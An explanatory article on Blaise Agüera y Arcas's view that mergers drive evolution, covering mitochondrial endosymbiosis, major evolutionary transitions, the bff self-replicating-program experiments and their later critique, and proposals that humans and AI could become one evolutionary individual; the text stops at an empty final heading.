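# Blaise Agüera y Arcas on symbiogenesis, major evolutionary transitions, and humans and AI

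## Symbiogenesis, mitochondria and the major transitions in evolution

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is an AI researcher, a vice president at Google and the chief technology officer of its Technology & Society unit. According to The Transmitter's profile *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, he also founded Paradigms of Intelligence, a group that does basic research on AI, neural computing, evolution and artificial life. He published two books in 2025, *What Is Life?* and *What Is Intelligence?*, and the first is also the opening part of the second. He argues in them that life grows more complex mainly through mergers, and that humans and AI are now entering one.

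Agüera y Arcas's argument rests on two ideas from biology. One is symbiogenesis, the origin of a new kind of organism through the lasting merger of different ones. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that he takes this idea from the evolutionary biologist Lynn Margulis. The other is John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's theory of major transitions, which are evolutionary changes after which units that once replicated separately replicate only as parts of a larger whole. Agüera y Arcas adds the arrival of AI to their list of transitions in *Evolutionary Transition*, chapter 10 of the longer book, which the publisher Antikythera has put online.

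### From lichens to Margulis's 1967 paper

Bacteria and archaea are prokaryotes, single cells without a nucleus. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms are eukaryotes, whose cells contain a nucleus and smaller working bodies called organelles. Mitochondria are the organelles that release energy from food. Plants and algae also have plastids, which carry out photosynthesis.

The study of symbiosis began with lichens. The Swiss botanist Simon Schwendener discovered that a lichen consists of a fungus and a photosynthetic partner, and in 1878 Anton de Bary coined the word *Symbiose* for such partnerships. Martin, Garg and Zimorski (2015), in *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, credit the Russian biologist Konstantin Mereschkowsky with probably the first full argument that one cell living inside another had produced a new kind of cell. In 1905, Mereschkowsky argued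 that plastids are reduced cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria. Botanists had already argued that plastids multiply by dividing, as bacteria do, which supported the idea. He thought the nucleus had also once been a separate microbe, but he did not propose this for mitochondria. Mereschkowsky's theory had no impact on biology in the first half of the twentieth century, according to Sato, in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*.

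Lynn Margulis, then Lynn Sagan, revived and extended the endosymbiont hypothesis in her 1967 paper "On the Origin of Mitosing Cells". Gray (2017) writes in *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis* that more than a dozen journals had reportedly rejected the paper. She proposed that three structures had once been free-living prokaryotes: mitochondria, plastids, and the basal bodies from which the whip-like flagella of eukaryotic cells grow.

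Researchers had by then found DNA inside the chloroplasts (the green plastids) of an alga, which encouraged her, but this did not settle the question because the DNA might have come from the cell's own nucleus. Through the 1970s and into the 1980s, biologists who favored an "origin from within" argued with those who favored an "origin from without". An organelle that arose from within should have genetic sequences closest to those of the nucleus, while one descended from a captured bacterium should have sequences closest to those of some living bacterium.

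Ribosomes made the test possible because every cell has these protein-building machines, and the sequence of their RNA changes slowly enough to compare across distant species. In *The Philosophical Approach*, Ford Doolittle described the early method to Gitschier. Researchers grew cells with radioactive phosphorus, extracted the RNA, cut it with enzymes and spread the fragments into a pattern they could compare between organisms. Chloroplast RNA and some chloroplast genes pointed to cyanobacteria as the ancestors of chloroplasts. Mitochondria were harder to trace because their genomes differ so much between species. *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* recounts that plant mitochondria, whose ribosomal RNA has evolved slowly, led researchers to a different group, the alphaproteobacteria. Researchers later found that jakobids, a group of single-celled eukaryotes,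 have a mitochondrial genome that looks like a shrunken bacterial one. A human cell therefore has two sets of ribosomes, one of archaeal origin in the main body of the cell and one of bacterial origin in the mitochondria.

The evidence for the rest of the theory is weaker. Researchers looked for a genome in the flagellar apparatus and found none, so Margulis's third case, the flagellum, lacks the kind of evidence that confirmed her account of mitochondria and plastids. Mereschkowsky's idea that the nucleus was a captured organism has little support either. Martin and colleagues point out that the nucleus generates no energy of its own, has pores open to its surroundings and, in many species, dissolves its envelope at each cell division, none of which is true of any free-living cell. Gray, who helped to establish the bacterial ancestry of the organelles, concludes that symbiosis was crucial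 to the origin of the eukaryotic cell but perhaps not as all-encompassing as Margulis first thought.

### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

*Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* estimates that the eukaryotic cell emerged around 1.5 to 1.8 billion years ago. The host was an archaeon whose closest known living relatives are the Asgard archaea. The bacterium was an alphaproteobacterium with all the genes it needed to live alone.

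How the bacterium got into the host is still uncertain. Textbooks often show the host swallowing it, but Gray noted that, as of 2017, nobody had found a free-living prokaryote that feeds by swallowing other cells. Asgard archaea do have some proteins that biologists had previously seen only in eukaryotes, so the host may already have had part of the equipment for engulfing things. Margulis later suggested that the bacterium invaded the host, as the predator *Bdellovibrio* invades other bacteria, although *Bdellovibrio* destroys the cell it enters.

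Once inside, the bacterium exchanged products with its host. In Margulis's version, the host could not use the oxygen that was building up in the atmosphere, but the bacterium could. In the hydrogen hypothesis, which William Martin and Miklós Müller put forward in 1998, the bacterium gave off hydrogen as waste, and the host needed hydrogen to live. The hypothesis predicted that the host was an archaeon and that every eukaryote would turn out to have mitochondria or to descend from ancestors that had them. Martin and colleagues report that both predictions came true, and *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, published in 2026, still finds no eukaryotes that never had mitochondria. These results tell us more about which organisms merged and when than about what they exchanged. Some researchers think that the bacterium instead began as a parasite on its host's energy,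 according to *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024).

The bacterium then lost genes. Many duplicated something the host could already do, and these disappeared quickly. Others moved to the nucleus. DNA often makes this move, and fragments of mitochondrial DNA still enter human nuclear DNA today, but getting a moved gene to work is harder. The nucleus has to switch the gene on, and differences in genetic code can garble the protein. The cell also now makes the protein outside the organelle, so it needs a targeting sequence that directs it back in. A gene that works in the nucleus usually accumulates fewer harmful mutations there, because mitochondrial DNA replicates often, sits among chemicals that damage it and, in most animals, seldom recombines.

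In humans the mitochondrial genome has shrunk to 37 genes. Thirteen code for proteins, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that help to build those proteins. *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells* describes an inventory, MitoCarta3.0, that lists 1,136 proteins in human mitochondria, so about 99 percent of them come from genes in the nucleus. The number of genes left in the mitochondria varies between species. The jakobid *Andalucia godoyi* keeps about 67 protein-coding genes, the malaria parasite and many of its relatives keep three, and some parasites that live without oxygen have lost their mitochondrial DNA altogether.

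The merger of two cells was decisive, but not all of those nuclear genes came from the bacterium. Gray notes that most mitochondrial proteins do not appear to come from alphaproteobacteria, and the cell must have recruited many of them from elsewhere. Across the eukaryotic genome, about half of the genes have their closest relatives among Asgard archaea. Of those with bacterial relatives, only 4 to 7 percent group with the alphaproteobacteria, according to *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*, a 2026 study. Many of the others arrived through gene transfer from microbes that never lived inside the cell.

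Veeraragavan and colleagues compared thousands of mitochondrial genomes to study why mitochondria kept some of their genes. They found that genes tend to stay if they encode strongly water-repellent proteins, which are hard to import, or proteins at the center of the energy-producing complexes. The second finding fits an older idea that keeping these genes locally lets each mitochondrion quickly adjust its own energy production.

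In the last step, mitochondria lost the ability to reproduce independently. They still divide, but only inside a cell and with proteins that the nucleus supplies. Mitochondria depend on their hosts slightly more than their hosts depend on them. Researchers have found one oxygen-avoiding eukaryote that has lost its mitochondria completely, but no mitochondrion is known to have gone back to living on its own.

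Other bacteria that live permanently inside hosts show some of the same changes. *A mitochondrion-like ribosome in an insect endosymbiont* (Fernández, Warren and colleagues, 2026) examines *Hodgkinia*, a bacterium that has lived inside cicadas for a very long time. Its ribosomes have lost bacterial proteins, taken up proteins from the host and changed shape in specific places, as mitochondrial ribosomes have. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that much of what happened to the mitochondrion tends to happen to any bacterium that stays inside a host long enough.

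### Three features and eight cases

For Maynard Smith and Szathmáry the origin of the eukaryotic cell was one event in a series. In their 1995 article in *Nature*, *The major evolutionary transitions*, they saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and no evidence that lineages in general do. Some have become more complex all the same, and the two biologists suggested that a few large reorganizations account for it. Agüera y Arcas summarizes their account of what these events have in common in three features:

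1. Smaller entities that could once replicate independently form a larger entity that can replicate only as a whole.
2. The smaller entities divide the labor among themselves, and the whole becomes more efficient.
3. New ways of storing and transmitting information arise to support the whole.

The table below shows the eight transitions listed in 1995. Its last column uses the evolutionary biologist David Queller's distinction between egalitarian transitions, which join unrelated partners, and fraternal transitions, which group relatives of the same kind. Queller classifies five of the eight in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, and the remarks on the other three apply his definitions.

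| Before | After | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments | Egalitarian if the molecules are of different kinds |
| Unlinked replicators (anything that gets copied, here genes) | Chromosomes | Egalitarian |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA and protein, with a genetic code | Neither: no separate individuals join |
| Prokaryotes | Eukaryotes | Egalitarian |
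| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Egalitarian |
| Single-celled protists | Animals, plants and fungi | Fraternal |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproductive castes | Fraternal |
| Primate societies | Human societies, with language | Neither: people still reproduce as individuals |

The list is less uniform than the three features suggest. The genetic code and human language are on it because they changed how information passes from one generation to the next, but neither turned separate organisms into parts of a larger one. Critics have objected to this inconsistency since the list appeared, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* singles out human societies as lacking the first feature. Many biologists now reserve the term "major transition" for events that produce a new level of individual. Szathmáry's revised list of seven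 transitions still includes human societies with language. That entry is among the most disputed, and it is also the one closest to AI, which Agüera y Arcas would place after it.

### Why relatives and strangers merge differently

The two kinds of transition begin with different advantages. Relatives benefit from numbers, since many similar cells or insects can together do things that one can't do alone. Unrelated partners benefit from each other's different abilities.

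They also differ in who gets to reproduce. In an animal body most cells leave no descendants, and in an ant colony most workers leave few or none. Hamilton's rule explains how evolution can favor this. As Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, sets it out for a helper that raises siblings in place of its own young, selection favors helping when

*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

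Here *b* is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, *c* is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and *r* is its genetic relatedness to the siblings or to the offspring. The cells of a body are clones, so both values of *r* are 1. In a family with one mother and one father, both are 0.5. In either case the two values cancel, so selection favors helping whenever *b* is greater than *c*.

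If an unrelated partner replaces the siblings, the left side falls to zero. Helping that partner then cannot make up for lost offspring through kinship, so each partner has to keep reproducing and has to gain from the arrangement itself. This fits Queller's comparison, in which fraternal transitions have a reproductive division of labor and egalitarian ones do not. The nucleus and the mitochondrion both still pass on their own DNA, even though their genomes have become unequal. Unrelated partners stay together because neither can do without the other.

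### What makes an evolutionary individual

Two organisms that depend on each other become one evolutionary individual only if they vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as a whole, so that natural selection can act on them as a unit. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, emphasizes that parent composites must produce offspring composites that resemble them. A beaver's dam can outlast its builder and affect later generations of beavers, but it remains part of their environment because the beaver and the dam do not reproduce as a unit. A eukaryotic cell does reproduce as a unit, with each daughter cell receiving a nucleus and mitochondria when it divides. A cell whose nucleus and mitochondria work well together leaves more descendants of the same type.

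Bourke's definition is stricter. It also requires an individual to be stable and physically discrete, with parts that act together toward common reproductive goals and little internal conflict. The last condition is hard to meet because parts that can still multiply may do so at the expense of the whole. For example, a mitochondrion that copies itself faster than its neighbors will become more common inside the cell even if it produces less energy.

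Sex would make this worse if sperm and egg both contributed mitochondria, because every fertilized egg would contain two competing lineages and a fast-copying variant could spread from family to family. In most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother. The mitochondria in an egg are therefore closely related, so outcompeting one another brings little evolutionary advantage, and a harmful variant stays in the line of descent it damages. Bourke considers inheritance from one parent to be how evolution resolved the conflict between nuclear and organelle genomes. In some species, though, mitochondria come from the father or from both parents.

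Each new level of organization can bring a new conflict. Larger bodies go through more cell divisions, which give more chances for the mutations that cause cancer. In many colonies of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males, and they limit this by preventing one another from reproducing.

Biologists disagree about how much such controls matter at the start of a transition. Jacobus Boomsma argues that they matter very little, because in his view transitions begin only in groups that are already closed to outsiders and whose founders are committed to each other for life. The mitochondrion met this condition when its host enclosed it completely and the two reproduced together. Bourke agrees that the first clumps of cloned cells had no conflicts to settle, but he disagrees about insect colonies, where a daughter could in principle mate elsewhere and replace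 the founding queen. By Boomsma's condition, a society is open as long as its members can find mates outside the group, and he holds that no major transition has ever started from an open society.

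## The claim that merging drives evolution, and the experiment behind it

Agüera y Arcas gives mergers a larger role in evolution than Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did. He made the claim in a talk at the artificial life conference ALife 2025, released as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Evolution “Doesn’t Need” Mutation* (2026). He praised the two biologists' work but said their eight or so transitions were only the most visible mergers. In his view, mergers happen all the time and at every scale, and most are lopsided, with something large taking in a small piece of something else.

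He also holds that mergers are the source of novelty in evolution. Mutation and selection can fit a finch's beak to its food, but on his account they only search an existing range of beaks and don't explain why life would become more complex. Mergers explain this because a merged replicator needs the information for both of its parts and for how they fit together.

He means this to cover programs as well as organisms, and he takes the link between the two from the mathematician John von Neumann. Around 1950, von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. His design had a tape of instructions, a machine A that builds whatever the tape describes, and a machine B that copies the tape. If the tape includes instructions for A and B, the whole system can reproduce, and its offspring inherit any change to the tape. Cells work this way, with DNA as the tape, ribosomes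 as machine A and the enzyme DNA polymerase as machine B. In the Mindscape interview *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation*, Agüera y Arcas argued that such machines must be computers, because they have to follow instructions in a loop and stop at the right place. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he equates machine A with a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and concludes that life is computational.

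### How bff works

Von Neumann designed his self-copying machine by hand. In late 2023, Agüera y Arcas began an experiment called bff to find out whether self-copying programs would appear without a designer. Two well-known earlier systems, Tierra and Avida, start with a hand-written program that copies itself. The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead.

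Each bff program, or tape, is a row of 64 bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the "soup" usually holds 2¹⁷ (131,072) tapes. The language is a modified form of Brainfuck, which has very few instructions. Ten byte values are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. A pointer moves along the tape and marks the current instruction, while two heads, head0 and head1, mark the bytes to read or change.

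| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move head0 one step left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move head1 one step left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Lower or raise the byte at head0 by one |
| `.` | Copy the byte at head0 to the position of head1 |
| `,` | Copy the byte at head1 to the position of head0 |
| `[` | If the byte at head0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the byte at head0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

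In an interaction, the computer picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end, runs the 128 bytes as one program and cuts the result in half:

A + B → split(exec(AB)) = A′ + B′

Here A and B are the two tapes, exec(AB) is the joined tape after it has run, and A′ and B′ are the halves that go back into the soup. A run stops after the computer has read 2¹³ (8,192) characters, if not sooner. Instructions and data share the tape, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner. In the standard runs, the computer also mutates the tapes by randomizing bytes at a rate of 0.024 percent. Nothing in the system scores or rewards the tapes.

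A replicator the team extracted from one run shows how an interaction can produce a copy. It reads the same in both directions, and its working part is the loop `[{.>]`. A simplified version has this loop in positions 0 to 4, its mirror image in positions 59 to 63, and nonzero filler bytes in between. In this example, the replicator is joined to a tape of 64 zeros, the positions are numbered from 0 to 127, and both heads start at 0.

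1. `[` finds a nonzero byte at head0, so the run continues.
2. `{` moves head1 one step left. The tape wraps around, so head1 lands on position 127.
3. `.` copies the byte at position 0 to position 127.
4. `>` moves head0 to position 1.
5. `]` finds a nonzero byte there and sends the pointer back to repeat the loop.

The next round copies position 1 to position 126, and the one after that copies position 2 to position 125. After 64 rounds the second tape holds the first one backwards, which is an exact copy because the program reads the same both ways. The loop goes on until the limit, but from then on it only replaces bytes with identical ones. Half the time, though, the replicator will be the second tape, and code in the first may destroy it.

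### How often self-copying appears

At first very little happens in a soup, because random tapes contain few instructions. Agüera y Arcas told Mindscape that in his early runs, on a laptop with 8,192 tapes and a seven-instruction version of the language, about two operations ran per interaction. After a few million interactions, the number suddenly rose into the thousands.

To detect this jump across many runs, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defined a measure they call high-order entropy:

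H = S − K/n

S is the Shannon entropy of the soup, the average information per byte if one knows only how common each byte value is. K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would output the whole soup, and n is the number of bytes. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the team used the soup's size after compressing it with a standard program. Random bytes have an S of about 8 bits and do not compress, so H is close to zero. If the soup fills with copies of one tape that has many different byte values, S stays high but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so H rises.

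The team ran each of the following versions 1,000 times. An epoch is one round of interactions across the soup.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random plus one working replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs test whether replicators were present by chance from the start. A single working replicator takes over about a fifth of the time, so a rate of 0.3 percent means that very few soups can have started with one. Switching off mutation did not make the jump rarer, although higher mutation rates made it come sooner. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

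Other languages gave mixed results. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, almost every soup jumped within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also arose in machine code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and in a variant of the language, the shortest was 25. The team suspects that replicators of these lengths are too long to arise by chance.

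### The mathematics of merging

Agüera y Arcas explains the runs without mutation as symbiogenesis. Any copy instruction copies at least one byte, so he counts tiny replicators as present from the start. Sometimes two copied fragments land next to each other, copy better together than apart, and spread as a unit. In the early soup, the code that does the copying lies wholly or partly outside the bytes it copies. Replicators that contain all their own copying code appear only about halfway to the jump, and he thinks they form when incomplete ones combine.

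In his ALife talk he turned this into mathematics by combining two older sets of equations. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how populations of prey and predators change:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey, y the number of predators and t time. The prey reproduce at rate α and predators eat them at rate β. Eating lets the predators reproduce at rate δ, and they die at rate γ. These equations never produce a third species, however long they run, which is Agüera y Arcas's complaint about standard population models of evolution.

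The physicist Marian Smoluchowski described particles that stick together, as droplets do in a cloud:

dnₖ/dt = ½ Σ₍ᵢ₊ⱼ₌ₖ₎ Kᵢⱼ nᵢ nⱼ − nₖ Σⱼ Kₖⱼ nⱼ

Here nₖ is the concentration of clusters made of k particles, and Kᵢⱼ is how readily a cluster of size i sticks to one of size j. (This K is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity.) The first term adds new clusters of size k. For example, a cluster of five can form from one and four or from two and three, and the ½ avoids counting each pair twice. The second term subtracts clusters of size k that have stuck to other clusters.

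In simplified form, the combined equation for bff is:

dxₖ/dt = Σⱼ Rₖⱼ xⱼ − xₖ Σⱼ Cₖⱼ xⱼ + Gₖ − Lₖ

Now xₖ is the number of copies of replicator k. Rₖⱼ is the rate at which replicator j produces copies of k, and Cₖⱼ is the rate at which copies of j overwrite copies of k. Gₖ is the rate at which mergers create k, and Lₖ is the rate at which mergers use it up. The last two terms follow Smoluchowski's pattern but are more complicated, because several fragments can merge at once and the result may keep only part of each.

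In Smoluchowski's equation, if larger clusters stick together readily enough, one cluster grows without limit in a finite time. Physicists call this gelation, and it is how gelatin sets. Agüera y Arcas identifies the jump in bff as gelation. He also estimated R from how replicator populations rose and fell together, and found that replicators about to merge were usually already helping each other replicate.

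As a test, he traced the ancestry of each new replicator and cancelled any interaction that would have given it too many levels of mergers. Cancelling about one interaction in a thousand was enough to prevent the jump. He called this a proof that complex programs need symbiogenesis.

### Merging or mutation?

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from his own group that Agüera y Arcas co-authored, undoes much of that proof. The earlier work could detect a replicator only once it had taken over the soup. *BFF* used a new detector that can find a replicator when it first appears, by running a program with random partners for five generations, repeating this several times and checking whether the program's bytes survive. The researchers then compared bff with simply generating random tapes.

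| Source of tapes | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| bff | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as common as those bff writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The third row is the hardest to reconcile with the merger account. The computer drew each of those bytes independently, so no fragments had joined beforehand, yet a replicator still appeared sooner than in bff. Much of what happens in bff before the first replicator may therefore just be instructions becoming more common throughout the soup.

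The comparison is less one-sided when the amount of change is similar. At first, about one byte in a hundred changes per interaction in bff. When the researchers mutated random tapes at that rate, they had to test 440 million programs with all byte values equally likely, and 19 million with bff's own byte frequencies. Both are slower than bff. Only the mixtures the researchers designed themselves were faster, at 4.1 million and 990,000 programs.

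Knierim and colleagues also repeated the blocking test. Under strict limits on mergers, replicators still appeared, somewhat later, but did not take over. Even when the rules forbade all copying, so that programs could change bytes only with `+` and `-`, 40 percent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. Because the block cancels the copies a replicator needs to spread, a failed takeover is poor evidence that mergers create replicators. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs in bff is "not an unusually powerful search operator". They still believe that recombination matters a great deal in biology, but they no longer consider bff a good model of it.

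"Zero mutation" may not describe those runs well. It means that nothing outside the programs randomizes bytes, but the programs still change one another's bytes. In an essay for Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas describes the early changes as "arbitrary and purposeless". A `+` that raises some byte in a neighboring tape is hard to tell from a mutation. Copying is different because it moves existing material to a new place, much as genes move between bacteria.

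He replies that code accumulates because only code can produce more code, so useful fragments become more common in the soup long before any tape can copy itself. The byte frequencies that Knierim and colleagues measured fit this, but favoring whatever gets copied most is a form of selection. He accepts that, and told Mindscape that bff had "absolutely rediscovered natural selection". His remaining contrast with Darwin is a claim about where variation comes from, and the 2026 results are evidence against that claim, at least for the first replicators in bff.

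The group also studied what happens after replicators exist. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used 32-byte Z80 programs and let those that solved a mathematical task interact more often. The first successful replicators needed the whole tape to copy themselves. A more compact type, which withstood mutations better and left room for code that solved tasks, later displaced them through ordinary competition.

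Populations that worked alone on a hard task consistently failed, while those that occasionally mixed with populations working on easier tasks succeeded. Mutation was on throughout, so the experiment does not separate its effect from that of mixing.

### From programs to chemistry

In Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas suggests that life arises wherever there is an environment that can support computation, a source of noise and enough time. The experiment also supplies a computer outside the soup that carries out every instruction and never wears out, whereas a cell has to build its own ribosomes. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts this with von Neumann's design, in which the replicator contains both a constructor and a machine that copies its tape. A bff program contains only the copier and leaves the rest to the computer.

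Machine Learning Street Talk, the podcast that released his talk, raised related doubts in its notes. It pointed out that the choice of language, tape length and step limit all shape the outcome. The experimenters also fixed the boundaries of the tapes, whereas a well-known list of open problems in artificial life includes creating organisms whose boundaries arise from the activity of their own parts.

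After the talk, an audience member objected that the programs get their function from the processor. Agüera y Arcas agreed but said the line between physics and computation can be moved. Von Neumann's machine also depends on a rule that applies at every point of its world, and people call that rule physics. This is a fair answer to the charge that bff cheats, but it doesn't help estimate how often real chemistry offers rules as convenient as bff's. The failure of SUBLEQ suggests that the ability to compute is not enough to produce replicators in any practical amount of time. He told Mindscape that he is interested in life as something more general than chemistry on Earth, and bff is better evidence about that than about how life began here.

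### How far the word stretches

Margulis's best-known case of symbiogenesis was a merger of different organisms. Agüera y Arcas also uses the word for bytes that start to replicate as a group, viruses that insert themselves into a genome, and programmers who build new software from existing functions. He also applies it to the origin of multicellular life, although an animal's cells are clones that stay together after dividing. Of the eight transitions on the 1995 list, at most half involved a merger of unlike partners.

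If every lasting combination counts as a merger, mergers are easy to find behind any gain in complexity, and the claim that they drive evolution becomes less informative. The claim would then cover much that biologists already explain by gene duplication, kinship or sex.

His better evidence comes from genomes. In the same talk he noted that only about 1.5 percent of the human genome codes for proteins, while much of the rest consists of virus-like elements and other DNA that can copy itself within the genome. Some of these elements have become useful. Mice without the gene *Arc*, which he traces to a virus, cannot form new memories, and another viral gene helps to build the placenta. These cases show that material from outside can become essential even in large animals, but mutation could still be a major source of novelty, since an inserted gene can go on mutating and selection still has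 to preserve it.

Margulis believed that mergers were the main source of new species, which biologists largely rejected. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that only her account of mitochondria and chloroplasts was widely accepted by the time she died in 2011, but he thinks she was right about the rest. However, closely related animal species mostly have the same genes in slightly different versions, as one would expect if mutation and selection had separated them.

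At the talk, a questioner asked how to represent symbiosis and the levels within it. Agüera y Arcas answered that whether to treat partners as cooperating individuals or as one merged unit is partly a choice of model. In his equation, the same relationship can go into R or into the merger terms. The larger unit is worth modeling when it reproduces as a whole, as a human body does, but he doubts there is a right answer for lichens and insect colonies. He was then asked what turns two symbiotic partners into something else, and said that one has to study the merger terms, not R alone, to see that a major transition has occurred.

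## Are humans and AI becoming one evolutionary individual?

Agüera y Arcas counts AI as a major transition because he sees it as the latest in a series of partnerships that people came to depend on. In the chapter Antikythera published online, he rejects the usual history of AI, in which machines pass from narrow to general to superhuman intelligence. He thinks AI became general once researchers trained large language models to predict text and began conversing with them, and that later gains have been a matter of degree. His own history focuses on when separate things began to live as one.

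### From farming to AI

The 1995 list of transitions ends with language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, which tied people to particular animals and plants, and then cities, which brought in machines and divided human work much more finely. To show how much this changed people, he compares New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people described by the linguist Daniel Everett. According to Everett, the Pirahã can go into the jungle with no clothes, tools or weapons and return three days later with baskets of food. They share what they have but specialize very little, so everyone learns from an early age to do nearly everything needed to survive. New Yorkers are highly skilled at a few things but could not feed themselves. Agüera y Arcas concludes that, like a single cell of a human body, they cannot survive alone. He likens writing, schools, banks and governments to a city's DNA because they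 carry the information that keeps it going.

Steam power came next. He compares heat engines with mitochondria because both gave their partners far more energy. Before the eighteenth century, wages and population in England had moved in opposite directions, because more people had to share what human labor could produce. Machinery broke this pattern by creating a surplus, which at first mostly went into a larger population and later raised living standards too. Electricity then acted somewhat like a nervous system, as trains began to run on common schedules and news reached whole continents at once. In 1924 only half of American households had electricity. A century later, water, transport and food supplies all relied on electronics.

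Agüera y Arcas argues that until AI, complex thinking took place only in brains, while machines stored information or followed fixed programs. He expects complex predictors to quickly outnumber people. He also describes pretrained models as compressed distillations of humanity's collective intelligence, because they learn from what people have produced, and so he considers them a form of human intelligence rather than an alien one.

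Agüera y Arcas makes a good case that people depend on more and more partners, but his comparisons with biology are looser. An engine supplies energy as a mitochondrion does, but factories build engines one at a time, and no child inherits one at birth. The New Yorker's helplessness also differs from a body cell's because it comes from upbringing. Agüera y Arcas writes that the Pirahã are just as human as New Yorkers, and a New Yorker's child who grew up among them would presumably learn to find food, whereas a mitochondrion cannot recover its lost genes by living somewhere else. And if AI is distilled human intelligence, it lacks the long, separate ancestry that the bacterium had when it entered the archaeon.

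### Planetary scale or a whole that reproduces

In a conversation titled *What Is Intelligence?*, after the book, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton asked Agüera y Arcas whether the relationship between human and machine intelligence was something like a ninth transition. Agüera y Arcas said it was. When Bratton asked for the criteria, Agüera y Arcas answered, "I guess, how big a deal it is on a planetary scale." He added that termites had been a big deal and the Industrial Revolution perhaps a bigger one.

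This was an offhand reply, and he sets a stricter test in the book, where he describes each transition as a momentous new symbiosis with consequences for the whole planet. An asteroid impact would not qualify, because it isn't a symbiosis. Flowering plants and the insects that pollinate them would qualify, since they depend on each other and have transformed life on land, even though a bee and a clover plant reproduce separately. The test also works badly at the start of a transition. The first cell with a bacterium living inside it made no difference to the planet, and its importance became clear only through its descendants.

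Biologists judge whether something is an individual by its structure, not its size. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) separates transitions that change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new unit of selection. AI could be the first kind of transition without merging with humans. Under Rainey's condition, a human–AI composite would become an evolutionary individual only if it produced offspring composites like itself.

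He acknowledges that a new partnership will not have evolved any means of reproducing as a unit. He argues that its surroundings can provide one at first, an idea he calls ecological scaffolding. In an experiment in his paper that demonstrates this, his colleagues filled 60 small wells with two strains of a bacterium that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers picked the 30 wells closest to yellow, used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start two new wells, and discarded the other 30. After 35 rounds the yellow communities were still there. In a second set, where the researchers picked wells at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

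The bacteria could not reproduce as a mixed community, but the plate kept the communities apart and the researchers moved them, which was enough for selection to act on whole communities. Rainey expects that with more time the two strains would evolve ways of keeping the mixture stable themselves, making the scaffold unnecessary. The experiment did not run long enough to show this. He suggests that laws and customs could serve the same function as the plate for humans and AI.

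### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

Rainey developed the idea with Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, in a 2025 opinion piece in *PNAS*. Bownds (2025) reproduces the piece's opening paragraphs in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread throughout the world that functions as one thing but does not replicate. It could arise without anyone planning it, because economic and competitive pressure could favor the systems that fit best into human institutions. Such a system would learn from people while shaping what they see, choose and believe.

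The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs Rainey and Hochberg see of humans and AI becoming one evolutionary individual. AI already influences which partners people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can access. People train AI systems, which then change how people behave. As people hand over memory and decisions to AI, managing without it may become harder. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a composite in which humans would supply energy and reproduction and AI would coordinate the whole. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their view that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" rather than a separate agent.

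Of these signs, influence over people's choice of partners bears most directly on evolution, because it can affect who has children with whom. But it changes the conditions under which people evolve, as cities and contraception have done, and does not by itself join people and AI into a unit. Natural selection also needs a population whose members differ, and a single worldwide composite of people and AI would have no rivals. Bownds reads the proposal as describing competition between cultures that have each absorbed AI in their own way. There would then be several composites, unless the cultures all ended up using the same few models.

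### Three ways a composite could form

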